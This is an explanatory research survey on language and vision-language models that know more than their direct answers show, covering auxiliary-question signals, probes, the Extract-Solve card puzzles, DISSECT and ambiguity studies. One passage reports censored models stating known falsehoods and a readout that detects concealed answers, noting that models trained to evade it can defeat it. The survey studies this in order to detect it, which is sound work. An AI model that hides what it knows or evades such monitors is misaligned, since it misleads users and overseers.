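# Language models that know more than they use: answers to auxiliary tasks as signals for a target task

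## What it means for a model to know more than it uses

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers don't always show what it has learned. It can get a question wrong even when it correctly answers several easier questions whose answers, together, would be enough to work out the right one.

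News articles give a clear case. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, "Does this article contain misinformation?" Its answers had an average F1 score of 0.57 across four collections of articles, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They then asked the same model nineteen narrower questions, such as whether the article lacks evidence and whether its headline misrepresents the body. Combining the nineteen answers statistically, without using any labels for which articles were false, gave a score of 0.78. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the gap between them still needs explaining.

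### Terms

Deciding whether the article is false is the *target task*, the one somebody wants solved. Deciding whether it cites an expert is an *auxiliary task*, which is related to the target task, usually easier, and informative about it. The model's answer to an auxiliary task, or the probability it gives that answer, is a *signal*. An *aggregator* combines several signals into one verdict, and it can be a vote, a fitted linear model, a program or the model itself. *Direct prompting* means asking the model the target question without using auxiliary tasks. The *integration gap* is how much better a model answers the parts of a problem than it solves the whole.

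Signals can come from a model's internal state as well as from what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some piece of information from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. *Chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. Prompting, probing and light training all count as *elicitation* when they aim to bring out an ability the model already has.

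*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well signals and detectors work. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false article a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still need a well-chosen cut-off before anyone can use it.

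### Knowing and realising

This report uses an operational definition of knowledge and leaves open whether language models know anything in the philosophical sense. A model *knows* an answer if some stated procedure recovers the answer from it. It fails to *realise* what it knows if that information does not shape its direct answer, and we call such information *latent knowledge*. The human counterpart is "unknown knowns", things people understand without being aware of them, though the operational definition makes no claim about awareness. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Pan and colleagues, 2023) includes this category in a quadrant it takes from Donald Rumsfeld.

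The procedure has to be part of the claim, since different procedures recover different amounts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build this into their definition. For a question $q$ they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, let a scoring method $S$ rate each, and compute

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{correct–wrong pairs in which } S \text{ rates the correct answer higher}}{\text{all correct–wrong pairs}}$$

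A scoring method is measured by how often it ranks a correct answer to a question above an incorrect one, which is similar to computing AUROC within that question. An external method can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method beats every external one by a significant margin.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. With two correct and four wrong candidates there are eight pairs to rank. The probability that Google's Gemma 2 9B would generate each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Prompting the model to say whether each candidate was true got five right, and a linear probe got all eight. So the model knows this fact to degree 0.375, 0.625 or 1, depending on how one looks. (Over three open models, the probe's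 average advantage over the best external method was 40% in relative terms.)

This definition is so permissive that a probe given enough labelled examples could learn the facts itself, and the "recovered" knowledge would then be in the probe rather than the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore forbid fitting the scoring method on the facts it will be tested on. Auxiliary questions carry a similar risk, because whoever writes them may include the answer in the wording.

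### Absent, unused and withheld knowledge

When a model's direct answer is wrong, the model may lack the knowledge, have it but fail to use it, or withhold it because of its training or instructions. The wrong answer can look the same in all three cases.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use. To test whether a model *encodes* a fact, the paper gives it the source text up to the point where the fact appears, then has it finish the sentence or answer a question. The model encodes the fact if more than half of its gradable answers are right on at least one of these tasks. It *knows* the fact if it passes the same threshold on all four plain questions about it, two in the order of the source text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models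 of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they did not know roughly a quarter to a third of them.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A second result is harder to explain by the definitions. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not directly know, but only 5–20% of the facts it did not encode. If reasoning only produced better guesses, we would expect the two rates to be closer.

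Withheld knowledge also occurs in models that were not built for experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that open models trained by their Chinese developers to censor political topics often state falsehoods on those topics. The same models sometimes answer correctly, and they can classify their own false answers with good accuracy.

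In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) looked for an internal signal that distinguishes a model hiding an answer from one that doesn't know it. Dingeto instructed eight open models to answer multiple-choice questions contrary to what they knew, then read the hidden state at the end of each option. The readout uses a direction that separates right options from wrong ones on questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal. It identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer anyway and 0.25 for guessing. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge, the readout's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model had never been able to answer. A model trained to evade the readout can defeat it.

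The readout indicates whether a model knows an answer. It would presumably also be high for an answer that the model knows but fails to use, so telling unused knowledge from withheld knowledge requires a further test, such as removing the instruction to conceal.

### Why abilities stay tied to question formats

Next-token training plausibly explains why stored information goes unused. Each training step makes the token that came next a little more probable, given the tokens before it. If a text names the band Oasis and then the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig, the model learns to predict the club from the band but not the band from the club.

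The measurements of Calderon and colleagues fit this account. Among facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when it reversed that order. Models did no worse on reverse questions when given a list of options, so they could recognise the link but not reliably produce it. Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, but its direct recall of encoded facts dropped from 84.6% to 63.3%.

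The same account may extend to judgements. Complaints about missing sources and misleading headlines are common in ordinary text, while a full article followed by a one-word verdict on its truth is presumably rare. A model would therefore get more practice at judging sources and headlines than at judging whether a whole article is true. This extension is conjecture, since the experiments above tested single facts.

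### How weak signals add up

Take an input $x$ and auxiliary yes/no questions $q_1, \dots, q_d$. Each signal is the probability the model gives to "yes":

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, q_j)$$

A linear aggregator weighs the signals, adds them, and squeezes the total into a probability for the target:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

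The weight $w_j$ is positive if a "yes" to $q_j$ is evidence for the target and negative if it is evidence against, and $b$ is the baseline. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use this form to predict whether a model's own answer is right. They add that answer to the input and ask the model roughly 50 follow-up questions. They compare the questions to the weak learners in boosting, which combines many poor classifiers into one good one, and find that adding questions improves the predictions by smaller and smaller amounts.

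The arithmetic behind this is old. Suppose five signals are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.65^k\, 0.35^{5-k} = 0.336 + 0.312 + 0.116 \approx 0.765$$

If five signals are each right 65% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 76.5% of the time. With nineteen such signals, it would be right about 91% of the time. This gain comes from independence, because five copies of one signal are right and wrong together and their majority stays at 65%. If the five act as copies on half of the inputs and independently on the other half, the vote is right about 71% of the time. Real checklists lie somewhere between full independence and exact copying, because an article that cites no documents probably cites no experts either. A plain majority counts such related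 signals as separate votes, which Leite and colleagues give as one reason to avoid it.

Their other reason is unequal accuracy. Let one signal be right 90% of the time and four others 60%, again independently. The plain majority is right only 78.6% of the time, which is worse than listening to the good signal alone. If both target answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives each signal a vote of size

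$$\lambda_j = \ln \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is its accuracy. These are *log-odds weights*. The 90% signal gets 2.20 and each 60% signal gets 0.41, so the four weak ones together (1.62) cannot overrule the strong one, and accuracy returns to 90%. It would take six weak signals, all in agreement, to outvote it. In the linear formula, with $z_j$ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no and "yes" pointing towards the target, this corresponds to $w_j = 2\lambda_j$ and $b = -\sum_j \lambda_j$.

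The simple way to get the accuracies is from labelled examples. *Weak supervision*, which combines many noisy sources in place of human-made labels, instead uses a *label model* to estimate the sources' reliability from how they agree and disagree.

### Four sources of a gain, and how to tell them apart

When auxiliary questions beat direct prompting, the gain can come from the model's latent knowledge. It can also come from the question writer's expertise, the labels used to fit the aggregator, or the extra computation used to answer many questions.

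To test how much of the gain depends on the model's knowledge, researchers can replace the model with a much weaker one, or with a program that counts words, while keeping the same questions and aggregator. Any gain that remains did not depend on what the larger model knew. For example, one of the nineteen news questions asks about capital letters and repeated exclamation marks, which a few lines of code could detect.

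Whoever writes the questions also supplies information about the target, even when no article is labeled. Most of the nineteen questions come from a group of web-credibility specialists, and each is worded so that "yes" counts against the article. One control puts the full checklist into the direct prompt and asks for a single verdict. Another has the model write its own questions from only a description of the target task. Sam and colleagues used a stricter control, replacing their follow-up questions with unrelated text. The follow-up questions generally did better, but the unrelated text also yielded useful signals, so some of the predictive power in their setting has little to do with the content of the questions.

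To make the comparison fair on labels, one can give direct prompting the same labelled examples as the auxiliary method, either to fit a cut-off on its probability of "yes" or to fine-tune the model. Leite and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which then reached 0.67 when it judged articles directly, compared with 0.78 for the combined signals without labels. One can also remove the labels from the auxiliary method and combine its signals by a plain vote.

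Reading a labels control takes some care, because labels can do two different jobs. They can teach a new ability, or they can show a model which of its existing abilities the task calls for. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose to measure what training adds:

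$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum adds up the model's loss on each label just before it trains on that label. The subtracted term is the loss the finished model would have on $n$ new examples. The difference is the predictive information the model has absorbed, and it is close to zero when the labels are random. A quick early rise in this difference may reflect only the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens.

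Very little training can unlock an ability. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So a model that improves a lot after training on a few labels may already have had the knowledge it needed.

Auxiliary questions may also help simply because they add computation. Nineteen questions mean nineteen passes over the article, and more processing can help whatever its content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 0.206 to 0.262 on one set of factual questions and from 0.457 to 0.554 on another. A single "Let me think." helped less,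 so the length mattered. They then gave the model a list of related facts taken from its own reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, and this helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. Computation and content both contribute, so an auxiliary-question method should at least beat filler of equal length.

A more practical control uses the same number of tokens to sample several chains of thought on the target question and takes the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In 2024 *Reasoning in Token Economies* compared seven reasoning strategies at matched token budgets and found self-consistency very competitive. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling also beats two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work using the same number of tokens.

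The control is somewhat less demanding on stronger models, where *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from more samples level off early and sometimes reverse. A single long chain of thought may then be a stronger control, provided the prompt asks for it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia-style questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models do not reason their best by default when recalling facts. A comparison with direct prompting that omits this instruction can therefore overstate what the auxiliary questions add.

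## Vision-language models that read every fact and still choose wrongly

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Images are convenient for finding an integration gap because one picture can hold many separate facts, so researchers can ask about each fact alone and then ask a question that needs all of them. Dai, Wang and Xie did this with computer-generated cards in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), so they knew every fact and could check every answer exactly.

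Each card gives one item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the other items it is compatible with. The model gets a grid of two, four, six or eight cards and must choose three (or both, when there are only two). The chosen items must stay within a cost budget, a weight budget and a limit on items of one type, include a required colour, and all be compatible with each other. Each grid size has 400 puzzles, each with exactly one valid answer.

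A smaller puzzle of the same kind, without weights and types, can be solved by hand. Suppose the model must pick three of these four cards, with a total cost of at most 23, at least one yellow card, and no incompatible pair:

| Card | Cost | Colour | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yellow | B, C, D |
| B | 9 | blue | A, C |
| C | 5 | red | A, B, D |
| D | 4 | blue | A, C |

There are four ways to choose three cards:

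- B, C and D are the cheapest at 18, but none is yellow, and B is incompatible with D.
- A, B and D cost exactly 23 and include a yellow card, but B and D clash again.
- A, B and C are all compatible and include a yellow card, but they cost 24.
- A, C and D cost 19, include a yellow card and are all compatible, so this is the answer.

Reading these cards takes twelve independent lookups, but choosing among them takes sums and pairwise checks across whole triples. Eight cards form 56 triples, and a triple can meet two of the three conditions and still be wrong. The prompt also requires the model to return only its choice, in a fixed format, so it cannot write down a sum or cross off a triple as a person would.

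### Good reading, poor choices

Dai and colleagues measure *local recovery*, whether the model can report the facts, and *global validity*, whether the chosen set meets all the conditions. The model succeeds at local recovery on a puzzle only if it gets every attribute of every card right.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters, read all 8,000 cards correctly when shown one at a time. Its global validity was 99.75% with two cards, 53% with four, 18% with six and 5.75% with eight. Google's Gemma-3-27B also read every isolated card correctly, but its choices from eight cards were valid only 19.75% of the time.

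With two cards the model has to choose both, so 99.75% is easy to reach. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time with four cards, 5% with six and 1.8% with eight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B does about two to four times as well as guessing at these sizes, and Gemma-3-27B does about eleven times as well with eight cards. Both models use some of what they can read, but much less than they would need to choose correctly.

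A card on its own is easier to read than the same card in a crowded grid, so errors in reading the grid might explain the bad choices. To test this, Dai and colleagues asked the local questions again with the full grid in view, and scored only the puzzles where the model got all of them right:

$$P(\text{valid choice} \mid \text{every local answer correct on the same grid})$$

Qwen2.5-VL-3B passed this filter on 362 of the 400 eight-card puzzles, but only 5.80% of its choices on those were valid. InternVL3-8B, another open model, passed on 389, and 13.37% of its choices on those were valid. Misreading the grid explains very little of the failure in these two models. The check covers four models of at most 8 billion parameters, one of which read only eight grids without error. It does not include Gemma-3-27B, so we know only that Gemma can read cards in isolation.

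The filter also can't guarantee that the model had the facts right while it was choosing, because the model answers the local questions and makes its choice in separate runs.

The models still usually chose wrongly when they were given the same facts as text, so images are not the main obstacle either. Gemma-3-27B improved, but only to 33.5% correct, and Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse with text (9.75%) than with images (12.5%).

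### Which part of the choice is hard

The models can usually find the right cards in the grid and name them when told what to look for, so difficulty with this step doesn't fully explain their low scores on the original task. Dai and colleagues tested this by describing each card in the answer, for example by its cost, and asking which cards matched. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the whole set correctly 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out the set itself. The lowest score among the four models was 65.75%, still far above any model's score on the original task.

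They then kept only some of the conditions, which makes the task easier because the model has less to check and more triples count as correct. The table separates these effects by including the score from random guessing, calculated from the average number of valid triples that Dai and colleagues report.

| Conditions kept (eight cards) | Valid triples out of 56 | Random guess | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
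| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 95.25% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 49.5% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 29.75% |
| All | 1 | 1.8% | 13.25% |

The model handles colours and types well. It is much weaker at adding up costs and weights, and at checking whether three items are all compatible.

Meeting all the conditions together seems to add little extra difficulty. If the model met each group of conditions independently, at the same rate as when it faced that group alone, it would meet all three about 14% of the time (0.9525 × 0.495 × 0.2975). It actually scored 13.25%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same calculation gives 4.2%, and the model scored 6%. The conditions aren't independent, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from sums and pairwise checks, each of which already requires facts from several cards, rather than from combining different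 kinds of condition.

A second task asks for the cheapest route between two points in a network, where each card gives one connection and its cost. Four models read all 16,000 isolated connection cards correctly. They found the route 94% to 99.75% of the time with four connections in view, but only 13.25% to 42.5% of the time with sixteen. The low scores are surprising because picking the three cheapest cards is enough to solve these puzzles. The correct route always has three connections, and every other connection costs more than the whole route. Reading errors may play a larger part here, since Dai and colleagues tested reading only on isolated cards in this version. Gemma-3-12B rose from 40.5% to 71.25% when it received the connections as text. A stricter version, which removed the shortcut and tested reading on the full grid, showed the same gap between reading and choosing.

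### Does the model work out the answer internally?

A model might find the right triple internally but not output it. Dai and colleagues tested for this using linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One set of probes predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid triple, and another predicted whether the model's answer would be valid.

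With four cards shown as an image, the probes for membership had AUROCs above 0.95. With eight cards, the averages for the four models fell to between 0.685 and 0.729, while the probes for correctness reached only 0.521 to 0.611. So the hidden states carry some information about which cards belong in the answer, even when the model is likely to get it wrong. But this doesn't show that they contain a full solution, because a probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.7 for single cards from partial clues, such as a card having few compatible partners. Dai and colleagues likewise decline to conclude that the model has solved the puzzle internally.

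Their other experiment used *activation patching*, which replaces a model's hidden states. They altered one card outside the valid triple to make it tempting (cheap, light and the required colour) but incompatible with the other items, so the correct answer stayed the same. They kept the cases where the model solved the original puzzle but failed the altered one. Then they reran the altered puzzle, overwriting the hidden states at one layer with those from the original run.

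For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, overwriting the states at all prompt positions with those from the original puzzle, at the first of the model's 36 layers, restored a valid answer in 96% of 99 cases. States from an unrelated puzzle restored none. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because this is almost the same as giving the model the original puzzle, which it had already solved.

Patching the states at the prompt still worked 88% of the time at layer index 24, counting from zero, but only 3% of the time at index 27. Replacing only the image positions worked best in early layers, while replacing only the text positions began to help later, which fits with information moving from the image to the text. The experiment shows when a decision can still be changed, but not why the model fails ordinary eight-card puzzles, since it used only puzzles that the model could solve before the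 tempting card appeared.

### Leaving the combination to a program

If the model reads well but chooses badly, a natural fix is to have it only read. In the method Dai and colleagues call Extract-Solve, the model copies every card into a structured record. A short program then checks every possible subset and returns the one that meets the conditions. If no subset or more than one qualifies, the program returns no answer.

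| Eight cards | Direct prompting | Model copies the cards, then chooses | Extract-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75% | 5.25% | 92.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.75% | 10.5% | 96.75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14% | 10.25% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25% | 3% | 0.5% |

The middle column is a control in which the models copied the cards into text and then chose from the copy. This did not help any of the four models, so the large gains come from the program's search. The program found a single solution 3,137 times across all sizes, and that solution was correct every time.

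Extract-Solve failed with Gemma-3-4B because the model stopped after listing only some of the cards in 1,151 of 1,200 attempts, leaving the program with too little information. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the same problem on four-card puzzles, where Extract-Solve lowered its score from 53.25% to 36.5%. Small copying errors mattered less. Only 61.5% of Gemma-3-12B's eight-card transcriptions were perfect, but the program solved 89.5% of the puzzles because many of the errors involved cards or relations that did not affect the answer.

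The gain therefore comes from combining the model's reading of the cards with a search procedure supplied by the researchers. They also give the program the conditions in machine-readable form, so the model never has to interpret them. The method uses no labelled answers. It shows that the model's readings contain enough information to solve the puzzle, but not that the model has latent knowledge of the solution.

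### Giving the model room to reason

The programs in Extract-Solve can work through the options one by one, which the models had no chance to do in the main experiments. Dai and colleagues also gave a model that chance, on 195 eight-card puzzles. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer open model, gave valid answers 5.64% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 48.21% of the time when it first reasoned in writing about every card and condition.

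Dai and colleagues take the remaining failures, a little over half of the replies, as evidence that a sizeable integration gap survives step-by-step reasoning. Their formatting figures suggest a different reading. Only 104 replies (53.33%) contained an answer that the scoring program could parse, and 94 of those, about 90%, were valid. So 91 of the 101 failures had no readable answer, and only about ten were wrong choices. The 90% figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the model may have finished the easier puzzles more often. Still, these results give little support to the idea that the model reasons through the facts and then combines them wrongly.

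A version of the model trained for long reasoning scored close to zero. It reached its token limit in every run, so the score reflects that limit and not the model's ability to combine facts.

### Answering from a description instead of the image

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, looked for the gap in less artificial material: 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from school textbooks and exams, all of which need a picture. A model first receives the image and the question, with instructions to describe what is relevant and not to answer. It then answers the question from its own description, without the image. The measure is how much this improves on answering from the image directly:

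$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(\text{own description}) - \text{Acc}(\text{image})$$

A positive gain means the model extracted enough information to do better but didn't use it when working from the image. In chemistry, the gain was 0.8 points for each of three closed models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and between 5.6 and 10.5 points for the open models.

Describing an image first also gives a model more room to think. Kukreja and colleagues therefore asked the models to reason step by step with the image in view, and compared that with answering from the description. These are the chemistry results for the closed models and a selection of the open ones:

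| Model | Image | Own description | Image with chain of thought | Advantage of description over chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 74.6% | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7% | 69.5% | 72.1% | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 71.2% | 73.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 69.4% | 65.9% | +3.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 62.4% | 68.9% | 64.7% | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5% | 57.2% | 51.3% | +5.9 |
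| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4% | 38.9% | 29.4% | +9.5 |

Chain of thought more than eliminates the gap for the closed models. For the open models, it adds only 1.0 to 2.3 points, and answering from the description remains better. A longer reasoning mode raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 67.3%, which leaves 2.1 points of its original 5.6-point gap unexplained.

Another control gave models both their own description and the image when they answered. InternVL3-78B then scored 63.6%, hardly better than with the image alone and well below the 68.9% it reached with the description alone. So the extra pass alone does little, and removing the image seems to matter. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that the open models have a bottleneck in the components that connect vision to language. They acknowledge that closed models might avoid it in several ways, including by generating internal descriptions of images.

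In DISSECT, the model knows the question when it writes the description, so it can do part of the reasoning there, even though its instructions forbid an answer. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models with descriptions written without sight of the question. Each model's average score across several benchmarks fell by between 0.1 and 3.4 points when it answered from these descriptions. Some of the gain in DISSECT may therefore come from knowing what to describe, but the two studies used different models and questions, so this evidence is only suggestive. Descriptions are also an imperfect record of what a model has taken from an image, because it can leave out a detail and still use it in its answer (*VRIQ*, 2026).

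Other work from 2026 supports some form of the gap and offers a simpler explanation for it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse on problems shown as images than on the same problems in text, although the models could transcribe the images well. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that when a text problem comes as an image, models write much shorter answers and skip the step-by-step work they would otherwise do. Light fine-tuning on the models' reasoning from the text versions raised accuracy on images to at least the level of text. If so little training is enough, the models probably already had the ability and weren't applying it to images.

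This could also explain why simply instructing the open models in DISSECT to reason helped them so little. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces words in a problem with pictures, found a smaller gap in reasoning models than in others, but changing the prompt did not reduce the gap. Training a model to reason may matter more than prompting it to do so.

### Failed readings and failed combinations

A model can give a wrong final answer because it started from incorrect facts or because it combined correct ones badly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by changing what the model knows before it answers. Its benchmark, CADET, splits ten tasks into steps and records which steps depend on which. In one task, the model must find the dice in a picture, identify each top face, count the dots and add them up. If the total is wrong, the experimenters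 can put the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt and ask again.

Let NC be a model's accuracy without help, and IC its accuracy when it receives the correct answers to the earlier steps. The errors then divide into two parts:

$$1 - \text{NC} = \underbrace{(\text{IC} - \text{NC})}_{\text{removed by correct earlier answers}} + \underbrace{(1 - \text{IC})}_{\text{remaining}}$$

Hu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched on wherever they could set it. The models seemed weakest on "cognitive" steps, which involve counting, arithmetic, finding causes or multi-step reasoning. When the models were given correct answers to earlier steps, their average accuracy on cognitive steps rose from 0.41 to 0.72, which suggests that 54% of the errors came from earlier mistakes. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.59 to 0.84. Spatial and temporal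 steps improved much less, and kept 75% and 72% of their errors.

These numbers don't cleanly separate perception from reasoning, because some of the earlier steps also require reasoning, and a model that receives the number of dots on every die only has to add them. The help also shows the model how to break the problem down. When Hu and colleagues gave two models the questions for the earlier steps without the answers, average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.71 when they included the answers, so most of the gain comes from the answers. Even with wrong earlier answers, ten of the twelve models did better on cognitive steps than with no help, perhaps because a false worked example still shows what kind of steps to take.

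Usually one earlier step matters most. Supplying the correct answer to that step alone gave 84% of the gain from supplying the answers to all of them. In a task that required ordering views of a scene, for example, supplying only the correct camera viewpoints raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. The most useful step was rarely the one the models found hardest, so testing each auxiliary task separately is a poor way to decide which one to fix.

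Models also differ in whether they err more in reading facts or in combining them. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) asks models to work out a visual concept from one example that fits it and a few that don't. It then either gives them the correct attributes of each image or, much like Extract-Solve, passes their own readings to a program that reasons perfectly. Faulty reasoning lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores more than faulty perception did. Faulty perception had a slightly larger effect on Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.849 with correct attributes and 0.793 with perfect reasoning.

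### Whether models "cannot integrate"

The card experiments support a narrower claim. In the main results, eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they often failed to combine facts that they could report correctly. With written reasoning, the one model that completed the test solved most of the puzzles it finished. The closed models in DISSECT did best when they reasoned from the image. In CADET, more than half of the errors on cognitive steps disappeared once the earlier answers were right.

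Combining facts can also be a hard problem in itself. Finding a set of mutually compatible items is a version of the clique problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the number of items grows. With eight cards, a program can try all 56 triples, but a model that answers at once has to do the equivalent of that search in a fixed number of layers. *ConstraintBench* (2026) shows that much stronger models can fail on purely textual problems of this type. Claude Opus 4.6 met all the constraints in 85% to 90% of problems about production planning and locating facilities, but in only 10% of those about packing bins and routing vehicles. Such failures can occur without any special difficulty in bringing facts together, since a model can understand every constraint and still not find a solution.

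The network puzzles are better evidence of a real weakness than the card puzzles. In one version, the three lowest-weight connections always form the route, so a model doesn't need to search for it. The models still got the route wrong more than half the time when an image had sixteen connections. Dai and colleagues tested written reasoning only on the card puzzles, so it remains unclear whether it would also fix the errors on the network puzzles.

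## Models that recognise a faulty question and answer it anyway

The card puzzles required a model to combine dozens of facts, but an integration gap can also involve a single fact, such as whether a question makes sense. "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film, so a good reply would ask which one or cover all three. Here the target task is responding well to the question, and the auxiliary task is judging whether the question is ambiguous or faulty.

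### Ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that human annotators had checked for ambiguity. Of these, 425 have one reading and 575 have several. The annotators had also rewritten each ambiguous question as more specific questions with one reading each, which gives another 2,460.

Su and Cardie tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including two Claude 3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models. In the ordinary setting, the models responded to each question. In the judgment setting, a prompt defined ambiguity and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of possible readings. For the behavioural analysis, another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each ordinary reply as an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification.

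GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, though it recognised 68.7% as ambiguous. The models also rarely refused to answer.

The judge model's labels aren't fully consistent. On ambiguous questions, the judge labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer, none as refusals and almost none as containing a clarifying question, so at least 99% should count as "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. Even if every unexplained reply contained a clarifying question that the judge missed, GPT-4.1 would still have asked one for less than a tenth of the questions.

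The recognition rates are a bigger problem, because the models also call many sound questions ambiguous. These are averages over the ten models, calculated from Su and Cardie's results:

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an ambiguous question ambiguous | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Calls an unambiguous question ambiguous | 49.4% | 38.5% |
| Calls a specific rewrite ambiguous | 46.8% | 51.8% |
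| Asks for clarification on an ambiguous question | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Without documents, Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of unambiguous ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. GPT-4 called only 5.9% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, but missed 85% of the ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two best, calling 54.8% of the ambiguous questions and 30.4% of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable, since annotators can overlook a second reading.

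### What retrieved documents change

Many assistants search for documents before they answer. Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Eight of the ten models asked clarifying questions less often, and six recognised ambiguity less often. Su and Cardie concluded that documents widen the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it, but the difference between the two rates grew in only four models and shrank in the six where recognition fell.

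Subtracting false alarms gives a fairer measure of recognition. By that measure, documents helped nine of the ten models distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and the average difference rose from 12.5 to 20.6 points. The models became better at judging questions even as they asked for clarification less often, which supports Su and Cardie's conclusion.

However, documents made nine of the ten models worse at distinguishing an ambiguous question from its specific rewrites, and the average difference fell from about 15 points to 7. A rewrite presumably comes with much the same passages as the original. If those passages mention several films called *Annie*, a model may call even a precise question about one of them ambiguous. With documents, the models therefore seem to judge a question more by its topic than by its wording. Su and Cardie likewise suspect that models rely on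 superficial cues.

Documents probably discourage clarifying questions because they usually contain a plausible answer, which the model can give without asking what the user meant. They raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%.

### Faulty science questions

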